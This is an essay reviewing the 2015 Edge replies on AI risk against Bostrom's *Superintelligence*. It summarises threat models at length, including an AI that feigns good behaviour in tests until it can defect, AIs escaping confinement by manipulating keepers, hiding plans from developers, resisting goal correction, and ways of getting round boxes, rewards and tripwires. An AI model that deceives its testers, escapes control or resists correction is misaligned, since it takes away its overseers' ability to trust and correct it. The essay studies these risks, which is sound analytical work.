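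Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, expected programmers to create human-level AI in about twenty years, much sooner than Aguirre did, and saw no reason to fear it. He wrote that the Sun will eventually destroy the Earth, and that only AIs and people who have copied their minds into computers will be able to leave. He argued that AIs will have a non-violent scientific attitude, because science depends on a free and peaceful exchange of ideas, and that they will have nothing to fight people about, because they can expand into a whole universe. The armed forces Wilczek discussed employ many scientists, which is a difficulty for the first claim. The second conflicts with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result that a machine able to profit from both space and the Earth has no reason to choose between them. Tipler himself suggested that AIs might take other planets apart.

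Tipler reported that, by "a simple calculation", the supercomputers of 2015 already had the processing power of a human brain. Krauss estimated that a computer with the brain's storage and processing power would need more than 10 terawatts of electricity, about half or more of what all of humanity was using, while a brain runs on about 10 watts. Closing that gap of 10¹² would take about 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling. The largest supercomputers of 2015 used less than 20 megawatts, so the two physicists' claims imply power requirements for brain-level computing that differ by a factor of at least 500,000.

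At least one of them had made a large mistake, and Krauss's calculation also has a logical gap. A machine does not have to be as efficient as a brain to compete with one, because its owners can plug it into a power station. If they can supply 100 megawatts, the necessary improvement falls to a factor of 100,000, or about 17 doublings, and the wait falls from 120 years to about 50. Even that assumes the machine must match the brain's hardware, but today's models came to outperform people at many kinds of intellectual work without first doing so. In Ord and colleagues' terms, Krauss's arithmetic was correct but his model was inadequate. His confidence that people could end a partnership with a machine whenever the losses outweighed the benefits assumes that the machine would let them.

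The physicist John Mather, another Nobel laureate, agreed with Tegmark that no known law of nature forbids general AI. In *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride*, Mather (2015) expected general AI "fairly soon".

Neil Gershenfeld of MIT wrote in *Yes, But* (2015) that new technologies grow exponentially at first, which inspires wild hopes and fears, and then run into limits and level off. He thought this was already happening to AI. Growth does level off eventually, but the early part of the curve does not show how high it will go, and AI has kept improving in the nearly twelve years since. It would also be little comfort if AI leveled off well above human ability. Gershenfeld added that people have always been "simultaneously doomed and about to be saved". Tegmark and Bostrom's point about the Moon applies here too, because only people whose civilization has survived so far can look back on such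 a record.

In *It Is Easy To Predict The Future*, Raphael Bousso (2015) of Berkeley made a statistical argument that conflicts with Rees's forecast. He assumed that we are probably typical among all the intelligent beings, human or artificial, who will ever live on Earth. On that assumption, the chance that we are among the first 0.1% is 0.1%. If about 100 billion people have lived so far and machines go on to produce 10¹⁶ minds, we would be among the first 0.001%, so Bousso would bet heavily against that future. He conceded that people ten thousand years ago would have lost the same bet.

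If he is right, the argument greatly weakens appeals to a vast future, because the more future minds someone assumes, the less likely it is that we are living so near the beginning. It does not reduce the stakes for the eight billion people alive now. Bousso concluded that humanity will probably die out within a million years, and said that his reasoning could not show whether AI would be the cause.

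Freeman Dyson gave the shortest reply, *I Could Be Wrong* (Dyson, 2015). He did not believe that thinking machines were likely in the foreseeable future. He joked that if he was right, the question was irrelevant, and if he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts were irrelevant. But if he was wrong, the question becomes urgent. Dyson had been wrong before about what could exist. In 1967 he published an argument that a stable universe could not contain a type of particle that two of his friends had predicted, and an experiment at CERN later found large numbers of them.

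## What the short essays left out of the book-length case

In his Edge essay, Bostrom left out why superintelligence might be very dangerous and referred to reasons "that I have described elsewhere". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives those reasons in 260 pages, plus more than 40 pages of notes. The nine risk-concerned replies run from under 400 words to about 900, so every writer had to leave out most of the case.

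Two other books made a similar case for general readers. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention* in 2013, after interviewing Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, wrote *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a very short book that MIRI published.

### Nine steps

The core argument of *Superintelligence* takes up only a page or two. The first superintelligence may become so powerful that nobody can stop it. Unless its builders take special care, its goal may be as arbitrary as calculating the digits of pi. It would then have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anything that threatens it. People might threaten it, and they are made of atoms it could use. Bostrom concluded that humanity could quickly become extinct. Most of the book either supports these claims or examines ways of escaping the conclusion.

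In the table, a writer "states" a step if they assert it or argue for it, and "mentions" it if they touch on it in passing or in part. Writers not listed in a row omitted that step.

| Step | States it | Mentions it | Objection left open without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to superintelligence | Aguirre | Omohundro, Rees | Can anyone build one? |
| A fast transition from human level | Aguirre, Bostrom | Omohundro, Tallinn, Tegmark | Won't people have time to fix mistakes? |
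| Decisive strategic advantage | Nobody | Rees, Tegmark, Yudkowsky | Won't governments or other AIs stop it? |
| Orthogonality | Omohundro, Russell, Yudkowsky | Rees, Tegmark, Wilczek | Wouldn't a wise machine be good? |
| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro | Nobody | Why would it bother with us? |
| Perverse instantiation | Russell, Yudkowsky | Aguirre, Wilczek | Why not give it clearer instructions? |
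| The treacherous turn | Nobody | Yudkowsky | Why not test it first? |
| Limits of confinement | Nobody | Rees | Why not keep it locked up? |
| Value loading | Russell, Yudkowsky | Bostrom, Omohundro | Why not teach it good values later? |

Omohundro and Yudkowsky covered the most steps of the book-length case, with five each. Bostrom's own essay covered two. Tallinn touched on only one, when he called AI a "meta-technology" that might develop further technologies by itself.

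The essays explain fairly well why a machine might pursue something nobody wants. Bostrom's reasons for thinking people could not then stop it are decisive strategic advantage, the deceptive form of the treacherous turn and the limits of confinement, and no essay argues for any of these. Without them, a reader has good grounds to expect accidents but much weaker grounds to expect extinction.

### How quickly a machine could improve

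Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: writing AI software, copying a human brain into a computer in detail, improving human biology, connecting brains to computers, and organising people better. Having several routes strengthens the argument, because the others would remain open if AI research reached a dead end. He thought the biological routes would be slow, since even a genetically selected child takes years to grow up. He also noted that AI lacks obvious milestones. Researchers who had copied an insect brain would know roughly how far they were from copying a human one, but an AI project might look hopeless until shortly before it succeeded.

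He then asked how long it would take to get from human level to a machine far more capable than all of humanity. He called the transition slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. To compare these cases he wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As the system becomes more capable, it can contribute some of the effort itself. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where it contributes more than everyone else combined.

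When a machine does all the work of improving itself, with effort equal to its intelligence, I, the feedback loop can produce steady progress or an explosion, depending on how recalcitrance changes as I rises. Nobody had measured that relationship. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it cancels out the growing effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount each month. If it stays constant, growth is exponential. If it falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of growth is proportional to I², and the formula gives infinite intelligence after a finite time.

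Bostrom's worked example uses falling recalcitrance. Outside effort, c, doubles the machine's capability every 18 months until the crossover. From then on the machine adds its own effort:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

If c = ln 2 / 18 per month, and I = c at the crossover, the next doubling of capability takes ln(4/3) / c, or about 7.5 months. Capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The formula then breaks down, but Bostrom expected physical limits to intervene before that.

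He called the general formula merely qualitative and did not rule out a slow transition. He also conceded that nothing like a fast one had ever happened outside myth and religion. So far AI has improved over years, with people directing much of the work. That looks closer to his slower cases, but it is weak evidence about what would happen after a crossover.

On Edge he gave only his conclusion that this step would probably be quick. Readers who agreed with Pinker that engineers would have plenty of time for feedback would have found no reason there to change their minds.

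### Why a few months' lead might matter

A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to take over the world. Bostrom thought such a project might form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

He imagined a project that needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. Its nearest rival is six months behind. Although the two transitions overlap for six months, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

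In this example, any lead of more than three months has the same result. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century military and space technologies and found that the first country led the second by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months, so five of the six leads would have been long enough. But if the transition took ten years in the same proportions, the leader would need to be 30 months ahead, and only three of the six would qualify. The argument for a single dominant AI therefore depends heavily on the argument for a fast transition.

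A project could also finish first without taking over. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not conquer the world. Bostrom answered partly that an AI could protect its lead better than a human organisation can, because rivals can poach or bribe employees, whereas the parts of an AI need not have interests of their own. He also thought a sufficiently advanced leader might be able to sabotage its competitors.

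Three of the essays touch on this step, Yudkowsky's and Tegmark's in a sentence each. Rees came closest to describing a mechanism with his hyper-computer, but he first described dominance by "its controller", presumably a person. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky said about paper clips and still expect a paper-clip maximizer to keep bargaining indefinitely with equally capable machines that have other goals.

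Bostrom accepted that a balance of power might prevent any one AI from taking over, but he thought it would be a poor substitute for good goals. He compared relying on it to a billionaire setting up a charity and letting a random word generator choose its mission. The charity would obey the law and treat its staff decently, but it would waste the money.

### Getting exactly what one asked for

Perverse instantiation is Bostrom's name for satisfying a goal as the programmers wrote it in a way that violates what they meant. If they tell a superintelligence to make people smile, it might paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a grin. If they forbid it to touch the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it might put electrodes into people's pleasure centres. It could satisfy that goal even more fully by copying people's minds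 into a computer, recording one ecstatic minute and repeating it forever. A machine with the goal of avoiding a guilty conscience might remove whatever part of itself produces guilt.

Russell and Yudkowsky gave one example each, paper clips and smiling faces. A single example is weak because readers immediately think of a rule that would have prevented that failure. Bostrom went through one repair after another to show how often the next version also fails. He claimed that it is much easier to convince yourself you have found a solution than to find one, not that every version must fail.

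He also considered a less ambitious machine, which would stop searching as soon as it found a plan with a 95% chance of producing a million paper clips, rather than look for the best plan. Building a single factory would qualify, but so would turning the galaxy into paper-clip infrastructure, and the designers have no guarantee that the machine would find the factory plan first. The example is a little unfair, since the designers could presumably make the machine consider small plans before large ones, but they would still need some way to specify which plans are small.

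Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* focused mainly on this part of the case. He argued that people would have to specify their values completely and precisely, and that nobody is close to knowing how. Today his argument seems more convincing as a warning about scores used in training than about spoken instructions, which language models usually interpret as intended.

Bostrom had anticipated machines that understand what people mean. He thought one with the wrong goal might use this understanding to pretend to care about its programmers' intentions until nobody could switch it off.

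### The treacherous turn

Bostrom thought that testing a possibly dangerous machine in a closed environment before releasing it, as most people suggest, would fail because good behaviour there is useful to a machine whatever its goals are. An unfriendly machine would behave as well as a friendly one, since its testers would otherwise never let it out. He called the moment when a machine becomes strong enough to stop cooperating the "treacherous turn".

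A treacherous turn does not always involve deception. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. It starts by giving helpful answers and earning money because it has not yet found a better way, and only later discovers that it could put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Yudkowsky's smiling-faces story has the same form. Testers could in principle catch this kind of failure by giving the machine more options in a simulation, but that would not catch a machine that recognises the simulation.

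Bostrom also imagined how people might come to trust such machines. In his scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but engineers find that smarter systems make fewer of these mistakes. Over the years, people conclude that smarter AI is safer. By then, anyone who still worries has to explain a long record of false alarms, and large industries depend on the technology.

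Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Of 100 AIs, 50 have good goals and pass every test. Among the 50 with bad goals, 40 are naive and fail nine times out of ten, while 10 understand the test and pass. On average 64 AIs pass, and 14 of those, or 22%, are dangerous. Developers then make all the AIs more intelligent, so that 40 of the bad ones understand the test and only 10 are naive. Now 91 pass on average, and 41 of them, or 45%, are dangerous. The pass rate has risen by more than 40%, but an AI that passes is about twice as likely to be dangerous.

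This makes good news hard to interpret. In Gray Swan's tests, some of the most capable models of 2026 cheated least. Careful engineering would produce this result, but Bostrom also expected to see it before a treacherous turn. Since both accounts predict the result, it neither supports nor refutes his view.

Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from failed attempts at deception. To succeed, a machine would have to learn that deception is useful, and become good at it, before anyone caught it trying. Unless that happens in a single jump, developers should see some clumsy attempts first. Google's training run, in which a model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts, may be a mild example, although nothing suggests that the model had a long-term plan.

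Bostrom saw the same opportunity and proposed monitoring an AI's internal processes for the moment when it first forms the intention to conceal something. He warned that this might be impossible with some neural networks, because their inner workings are hard to interpret, and thought this might be a reason not to use them. The industry built its leading models out of neural networks anyway. He also suggested that an AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who shut it down would trust its successor too much.

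### Boxes, rewards and tripwires

Barrat opened *Our Final Invention* with an AI looking for a way out after its makers have disconnected it from the internet. Bostrom went through the possible precautions in more detail, including removing any robotic arms and putting the machine inside a metal mesh, because it might be able to send radio signals just by moving electrons around in its circuits. He asked how many similar weaknesses nobody had yet noticed.

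The larger problem was that a superintelligence might persuade or trick the person reading its answers into letting it out. Somebody has to read them, or there is no point in building the machine. Its makers could limit it to a text terminal, or even to answering yes or no, but each restriction makes the machine less useful as well as safer. He thought a box was worth having as an extra precaution, as long as nobody relied on it.

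One of his more ingenious ideas was to reward the machine. Its designers would make it desire secret strings of numbers. They would hand these over one at a time and could destroy the rest at once if it rebelled. The first string would be worth 99% of all the utility the machine could ever get, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on. Suppose the machine has a 1% chance of losing each string if it cooperates, and a 2% chance of losing the next one if it rebels.

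Cooperate: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

Rebel: at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802

The machine cooperates even if rebellion would guarantee it every later string. But it does so only if it trusts people to deliver the strings. If it thought there was a 3% chance that they would forget, go bankrupt or change the rules before delivering the next one, rebellion would look better. The scheme also assumes that people can tell whether the machine has done what they wanted.

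Bostrom also recommended tripwires, such as a fake internet connection that shuts down any machine that tries to use it. He added that a tripwire is useless if impatient managers simply switch the machine back on.

These precautions now seem almost quaint, since companies routinely connect their most capable models to the internet. None of the essays discusses confinement at length. Rees mentioned that a hyper-computer might infiltrate the internet. Contrary to the book, Omohundro thought that secure enough infrastructure could contain even the most powerful AIs.

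### When to teach the machine

Russell and Yudkowsky both wrote about giving machines good values, but neither explained why this has to happen at a particular time. According to *Superintelligence 20*, Bostrom thought that an unintelligent machine may be unable to represent anything as complicated as human values, while a superintelligent one could represent them but may resist attempts to change the values it already has.

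One way around this is to give the machine simple temporary goals while it learns about the world, then replace them once it has the right concepts. Bostrom called this motivational scaffolding. It requires a period in which the machine understands enough to receive good values but cannot yet prevent the replacement.

Language models already have a good grasp of what people value, and developers can still retrain them, so the period may be longer than he feared. In the fable that opens his book, a flock of sparrows decides to raise an owl to help build nests. Most fly off to look for an egg, while the few who stay behind try to work out how to tame an owl and find it extremely difficult without one to practise on. Developers have an advantage over the sparrows because they can practise on current models, though they do not know how much the models will change as they become more capable.

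### What Russell gained by leaving steps out

The argument in Russell's Edge essay doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a single dominant AI. Besides the danger to humanity, Russell gave a more immediate reason to study human values: domestic robots and self-driving cars will need to share many of them. A reader who finds *Superintelligence* far-fetched can still agree that a household robot should know what its owner wants.

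The shorter argument is harder to refute because it has fewer premises, and anyone who believes the longer one must also believe it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that very capable machines with slightly wrong objectives would do serious harm. If the longer argument also requires a fast transition (50% likely) and, given that transition, a dominant AI (60% likely), its probability falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%.

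But the two arguments have different conclusions. Slate Star Codex described the case in Russell's later book as "a much weaker proposition" than Bostrom's, without very fast transitions or swarms of tiny robots. The shorter argument supports research on machine values, which would be worth funding even if the worst outcome were a long series of expensive accidents. It does not establish the "species-ending problems" that Russell mentioned on Edge. A manufacturer can recall a robot that cooks the cat, and Russell would need to explain why people could not also recall a more capable machine.

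He had part of an explanation without realising it. One of his reasons for optimism was that machines can share what they learn about human values, but if they share a mistake, millions of them may fail in the same way at the same time. Slate Star Codex added that if everybody uses thousands of AIs for everything, from driving to choosing what people read, confining them all is no more realistic than confining the electricity supply. A society that depended on such machines might be unable to switch them off even if none of them resisted.

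This would be a different route to catastrophe, with many machines instead of one and no treacherous turn. It also seems closer to how companies have used AI since 2015. Russell did not develop it on Edge, and it would need its own argument, especially about why people would not notice the shared mistake while they could still manage without the machines. So the essay makes a stronger argument for a more modest claim, and its most alarming sentence claims more than that argument supports.

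### What the later books put back

Several of the nine returned to the subject at greater length. In *Human Compatible*, Russell answered some of the questions his essay had left open. He argued that a malicious AI would hide its malice and prevent people from switching it off, and that a clever enough one would find ways to affect the world from inside a box. He still did not invoke a single dominant AI, and according to Slate Star Codex, the word "singleton" does not appear in the book's index.

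In his Edge essay, Tegmark only asked whether there will be an intelligence explosion. Tegmark (2017) opened *Life 3.0* with a story about a team that accepts Good's 1965 argument and bets on such an explosion. The team keeps its AI confined while using it to earn money and gain political influence. In a later version of the story, the AI escapes by manipulating one of its keepers, a widower, with an imitation of his dead wife. The story illustrates the speed, dominance and failure of confinement that the essay left out. Tegmark also described a dozen possible futures, some pleasant, and did not claim that the worst was the most likely.

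Brockman went back to short essays for *Possible Minds* (2019), in which 25 writers, including Russell, Tallinn, Tegmark and Wilczek, discussed AI. The format had much the same effect as before. In his essay, quoted in the blog post *Frank Wilczek's simple answer to three contentious questions about AI*, Wilczek said that an AI could be conscious, creative or evil, because evidence from physics and biology makes a sharp division between natural and artificial intelligence very unlikely. This establishes that a machine could be evil, which was never the main worry of Russell or Yudkowsky. Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* records a later talk in which Wilczek expected a long period of coexistence, with people gradually merging with their devices, a much calmer view than his 2015 warning about armies of paranoid machines.

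In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put back most of what Yudkowsky's Edge essay had omitted. They concluded that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. A long story in the middle of the book follows an AI called Sable, which hides its plans from the company that runs it, escapes and takes over. They warned that the real route would probably be different, but thought the outcome much easier to predict than the route, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without following each molecule.

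The ice cube comparison is only as good as the theory behind it. People are sure an ice cube will melt because they have watched many melt and because physics explains why. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on the intermediate steps of their argument, including the ones that are hardest to test.

Yudkowsky and Soares also gave up the proposal that all nine had shared in 2015, which was to do technical research. Yudkowsky's Edge essay ends with people starting that research early because the problem is so important. Ten years later, he and Soares no longer expected it to succeed in time, and they called on governments to agree a treaty stopping the development of superintelligence everywhere. Someone could support the research after reading only the Edge essay, but a worldwide halt is much harder to justify without the rest of the case.

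## Why most contributors were not persuaded

Omohundro reported that contributors to the 2015 Edge question submitted their replies without seeing anyone else's, so they could not have persuaded one another, and an essay that dismisses the fear of AI is not a reply to Russell's or Yudkowsky's. But the arguments for concern were already public, and it needs explaining why so few contributors accepted them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, and Edge had hosted much of the dispute in November 2014, when it published Lanier's talk *The Myth of AI* with comments.

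According to MIRI, the commenters included Russell, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the software designer Kai Krause, and Russell answered a claim by Brooks. Two months later, Brooks and Krause both rejected the worry in their replies to Edge. Brooks's reply does not mention Russell's point about badly chosen objectives. He may not have read Russell's comment, though he had the opportunity to. MIRI adds that the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, called the arguments in that discussion "broadly representative" of those it had seen against taking AI risk seriously. So by January 2015 both sides had already stated their positions on the same website.

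### Counting the positions

The 32 computing essays on MIRI's list are a convenient sample for measuring the disagreement, but they are not an expert verdict. MIRI cautioned that psychology, neuroscience and economics also bear on the question. The following count is this report's own, and in it "the worry" means the concern that advanced AI could itself do catastrophic harm.

- Four essays share the worry, because they pass the test for a risk-concerned contributor: those by Omohundro, Russell, Tallinn and Yudkowsky.
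- Eleven share it partly. They grant a serious danger from very capable AI or ask for precautions, but dispute or leave out the rest. They are by Bach, Bongard, Dietterich, Hassabis and his co-founders, Hillis, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, Norvig, Alex Pentland, Tomaso Poggio, Bruce Schneier and Wissner-Gross.
- Eight reject it, because they treat the fear as mistaken or expect such machines to turn out well: Brooks, Scott Draves, Gershenfeld, Helbing, Bart Kosko, Krause, Rafaeli and Roger Schank.
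- Nine do not address it: Ross Anderson, Brian Christian, David Gelernter, Marti Hearst, Seth Lloyd, Ursula Martin, Tim O'Reilly, Terrence Sejnowski and Murray Shanahan.

The count is based on MIRI's excerpts for twelve essays (Anderson, Gelernter, Helbing, Krause, Lloyd, Martin, O'Reilly, Pentland, Poggio, Rafaeli, Tallinn and Wissner-Gross) and on the full text of the others, except the opening of Shanahan's. Five of the nine essays in the last group are among those twelve, and a passage that MIRI left out could move one of them to another group. But MIRI chose passages about AI systems' motives and the likely outcomes, so it would probably have included a clear statement for or against. The other twenty essays split 3, 8, 5 and 4 across the groups, much the same pattern as the full count.

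Two placements are borderline. Hillis could count as sharing the worry, and Gershenfeld, who thought it prudent to ask whether machines are dangerous, could count as partly sharing it. Moving both would change the totals to 5, 11, 7 and 9.

Outright rejection was a minority position. Of the 23 essays that address the worry, 15 grant at least part of it. Most of these writers count as unpersuaded because they did not make the full case, but the typical computing professional on the list was closer to Russell's view than a reader would guess from the loudest dismissals.

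### Performance without understanding

Five of the eight who rejected the worry doubted that machines would become capable enough to justify it. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, made the most careful case. He argued that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it can do everything else that a person with that skill could do. Chess programs on laptops already outranked every human player, but they worked by searching through huge numbers of moves. They did not know that they were playing a game, and they could not explain why a move was good or teach a beginner.

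Brooks's other example was a program that had correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The program could estimate how likely each pixel was to belong to the baby, but it had no model of how a baby's parts fit together. Brooks thought it could also label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby, and that the program would be useless to a robot that had to pick the baby up. He compared the fear of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives next.

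He was right about the programs of 2014, but his evidence gives him little basis for calling fears about thinking machines "not even remotely well grounded". He wrote that researchers had "no idea" how hard the remaining work would be or how long it would take. He also recalled that many researchers had once been sure that backpropagation, the method from which deep learning grew, had no future, and that they were wrong.

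A machine can also be dangerous without the kind of competence Brooks described. The chess program wins without knowing what chess is, and a program as good at breaking into bank accounts would do harm even if it could not explain its methods. On Brooks's account, people are safe because skill at chess does not carry over to anything else. That is a good reason not to fear a chess program, but it has failed as a forecast about later machines, since a single language model can now do many different kinds of intellectual work.

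Schank (2015) was blunter in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*. He had spent much of his career on programs that imitate human memory and had little respect for programs that rely on fast statistics. His example was IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "What is a leg?" and lost the point because the oddity was his missing leg. Schank concluded that Watson could name body parts but did not know what an oddity was.

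Schank thought people wanted household robots, and that nobody would have a reason to build one that could form a union with other robots. A useful robot would have to learn from its mistakes and understand complaints, such as that it had overcooked dinner again or that the children hated its song. He considered this far beyond what researchers could do.

Schank's list of requirements is close to what Russell said a domestic robot must learn about human values. Schank thought the difficulty of meeting them explained why nobody had such a robot. Russell worried about what would happen once companies could build one that cooks well but still misunderstands complaints.

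In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, the information scientist Kosko (2015) argued that there was nothing new to fear. A pocket calculator turns 9 into 3 when someone presses the square-root button. Similarly, a neural network turns a photograph into 1 if your face is in it and 0 if it is not. Kosko wrote that the two most popular learning algorithms dated from the 1960s and 1970s or earlier. Both were special cases of a standard statistical method that climbs a hill of probability to the nearest top. He thought additions and multiplications were unlikely to "suddenly wake up one day and take over the world".

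Brooks and Kosko reached the same conclusion but explained recent progress in incompatible ways. Brooks thought new scientific ideas had been critical, while Kosko credited faster computers. Kosko's explanation has held up better in one respect, because developers still train their models by backpropagation, with far more computing power, though the networks have a new design.

But Kosko's description is not reassuring. He wrote that this kind of machine only calculates some sums and picks the biggest, and the expected-utility maximizer that worried Russell does the same. The delivery robot crosses the frozen lake for this reason, and it does not have to become conscious first. Kosko was discussing programs that recognise patterns, which can do little harm as long as they only choose labels for photographs, but the danger Russell described begins when the same calculation is used to choose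 actions.

Several of the risk-concerned essays had an answer to doubts about timing. Bostrom's wide range of possible dates and Yudkowsky's point about the stakes both count against the argument that AI is not a problem because it is not coming soon.

These arguments are less convincing to someone who asks why researchers should start now. Yudkowsky's analogy of the approaching aliens assumes we have been told when they will arrive. Nobody has been given such a date for AI, and if capable machines were a century away, early researchers might spend their careers studying the wrong kind. Bostrom's case for recruiting researchers early is a better answer, but it takes up only one sentence of his essay.

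None of the nine really addressed Brooks's point that success at separate tasks is poor evidence of general ability. Aguirre largely agreed with it but worried anyway, which suggests that doubt about capability cannot explain the whole disagreement. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's essay also suggests this, since he had no such doubt and did not mention any danger. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter*, Sejnowski (2015) wrote that neural networks had kept improving as they grew to 12 layers and billions of connections, which is rare for any algorithm, and that they might soon solve harder problems. He looked forward to machines teaching people.

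His evidence came from chess, where people had improved by practising against programs. He gave a rating of 2882 for the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, and an estimated 3303 for Komodo 8, a commercial program. If the two ratings are comparable, Carlsen could expect to score about 8 points in 100 games. People can learn happily from such a strong opponent because its only goal is to win at chess, and nobody has to act on the result.

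### Norvig on what intelligence can do

Peter Norvig is the clearest example of a sceptic who understood the argument. He and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, Norvig (2015) accurately described a machine that maximizes expected utility and identified the same weakness Russell had, that if people describe "the wrong desires", they get the wrong results. He also agreed with the pessimists that nobody knows how to build large, complex AI systems safely and reliably.

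He replied that nobody knows how to build other large, complex systems safely either. The internal combustion engine has served people well for 150 years, but it also causes pollution, fights over oil and a million deaths a year. People have decided to accept that automated traffic lights make some mistakes a police officer would not. He treated the US Constitution as a document that specifies a country's desires. It mistakenly allowed slavery, and correcting that error with the 13th Amendment took more than 600,000 lives.

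This last example does not help his case much. The error stood for more than seventy years because the people who benefited from it were prepared to fight for it, and Omohundro had predicted that a machine would also protect its goals from correction. The side that wanted the correction could eventually win a war because its opponents were people of roughly equal ability. Whether people could win a similar dispute with a machine depends on how much its intelligence would help it.

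Norvig thought greater intelligence would help less than the worriers assumed. He accused I. J. Good of turning intelligence into a "monolithic superpower", noting that the smartest person is not always the most successful. He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about news from the Middle East without finding a solution. He was pretty sure that Bostrom's "speed superintelligence", which thinks as well as a person but a thousand times faster, would not have found one either. In that hour it would have done 1,000 hours of thinking, or about six months of full-time work, but diplomats have already spent far longer on the problem.

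Norvig was probably right about the Middle East, but peace is an unusually hard test because, unlike doing damage, it requires the consent of people who want incompatible things. Six months may be plenty for a skilled programmer to break into a hospital's computers, and a machine that could do it in an hour could attack another hospital in the next. Norvig also imagined a single fast thinker, whereas Omohundro expected machines to copy themselves.

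Others shared Norvig's doubt. Poggio, whose essay MIRI excerpted, thought of intelligence as a set of solutions to independent problems, so he saw little reason to fear that a superhuman machine would appear suddenly. He still wanted safety measures and constant monitoring, perhaps by an independent international body. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote on Edge that people are "damned hard to kill" and expected them to prevail.

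The risk-concerned essays were weakest on this point. Tegmark wrote that people control tigers by being smarter, but that is the example of one species, and people gained that control over thousands of years and in large groups. Yudkowsky wrote that what an extremely powerful mind wants is probably what will happen, which assumes the point that Norvig disputed. Bostrom had argued for that point at length in his book. Norvig evidently knew the book's ideas, since he used one of its terms, but they had not convinced him, and nothing in the nine essays would have been more convincing.

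### Robot uprisings

Many contributors rejected a claim that none of the nine had made. On Edge, the psychologist Matthew Lieberman wrote that he was not too worried about "Schwarzenegger-looking machines" that want to eliminate humans. Michael Norton, of Harvard Business School, described the common fear as a computer bug that causes computers to revolt. On his blog, Rough Type (2015), the writer Nicholas Carr assured readers that thinking machines would not turn them into servants or pets and would keep doing "the bidding of their human programmers". Krause called the idea of one large machine taking over "laughable" and said Hollywood should be ashamed of itself. Brockman had asked for replies that left out science fiction, but this helped less than Bostrom had hoped.

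Yudkowsky's answer to this group is the best in the collection. He wrote that the worrying scenario is one where designers get what they programmed, which may not be what they wanted, and that it does not involve machines coming to resent people. Carr was reassured that machines carry out their programmers' instructions, but a machine that does so exactly is the kind that covers the universe with smiley faces. Tegmark makes a similar point in two sentences with his example of the dam and the anthill. Contributors could not have seen either essay, but Russell had drawn the same distinction in November.

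The cognitive biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch had "no fear of an AI uprising" because silicon chips lack what he calls nano-intentionality, the ability of living cells to rearrange their own molecules in response to what happens around them. Without it, he thought, the symbols in a computer mean nothing until a person interprets them. But he also warned that several minor bugs in interconnected systems with too much power could cause a catastrophic failure, and he thought people had already seen a milder version in the global financial crisis.

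Fitch thus believed that machines that understand nothing could cause a catastrophe. Russell's argument depends on little more than this, since it works for a machine that is not conscious. The two men differed mainly over whether such a machine could also be good at pursuing a goal.

Draves, a software artist, also expected people and machines to get along. He argued that when evolution produced multicellular organisms or brains, the new system worked with the old one instead of replacing it. But in both cases the new system was made of the old one. The history of human species is a less comforting precedent. Omohundro put their number at 27 or more, and only one survives.

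Misreading the argument did not always lead contributors to dismiss it. The journalist William Poundstone first thought the fear of Frankenstein-like AI was overblown, but he explained in *Can Submarines Swim?* (Poundstone, 2015) why he had changed his mind. A survey would have counted him as persuaded, though his reason had little to do with Russell's. He noted that companies such as Honda and Sony already built cute robots with little purpose except publicity. As the technology became cheaper, he expected hobbyists and hackers to get hold of it, and some of them to want to create machines with a will of their own.

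### Other subjects and nearer harms

Nine computing essays do not address the worry, because Brockman's prompt invited almost anything. Christian thought that now that phones can supply facts, asking a person for one has become slightly rude, like using someone as a paperweight. In *eGaia*, Hearst (2015) described a world full of sensors, including street lamps in Copenhagen that would light up only for a passing cyclist. Shanahan asked whether a human-level AI would suffer if people frustrated all its goals, and whether anyone should build one.

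Not every contributor who left out the danger was indifferent to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* (2015) lists Shanahan as an organiser of a session on the future of AI, along with Bostrom, Tallinn, Tegmark and Gary Marcus. Shanahan was evidently interested in the same questions but wrote his Edge reply about a different one.

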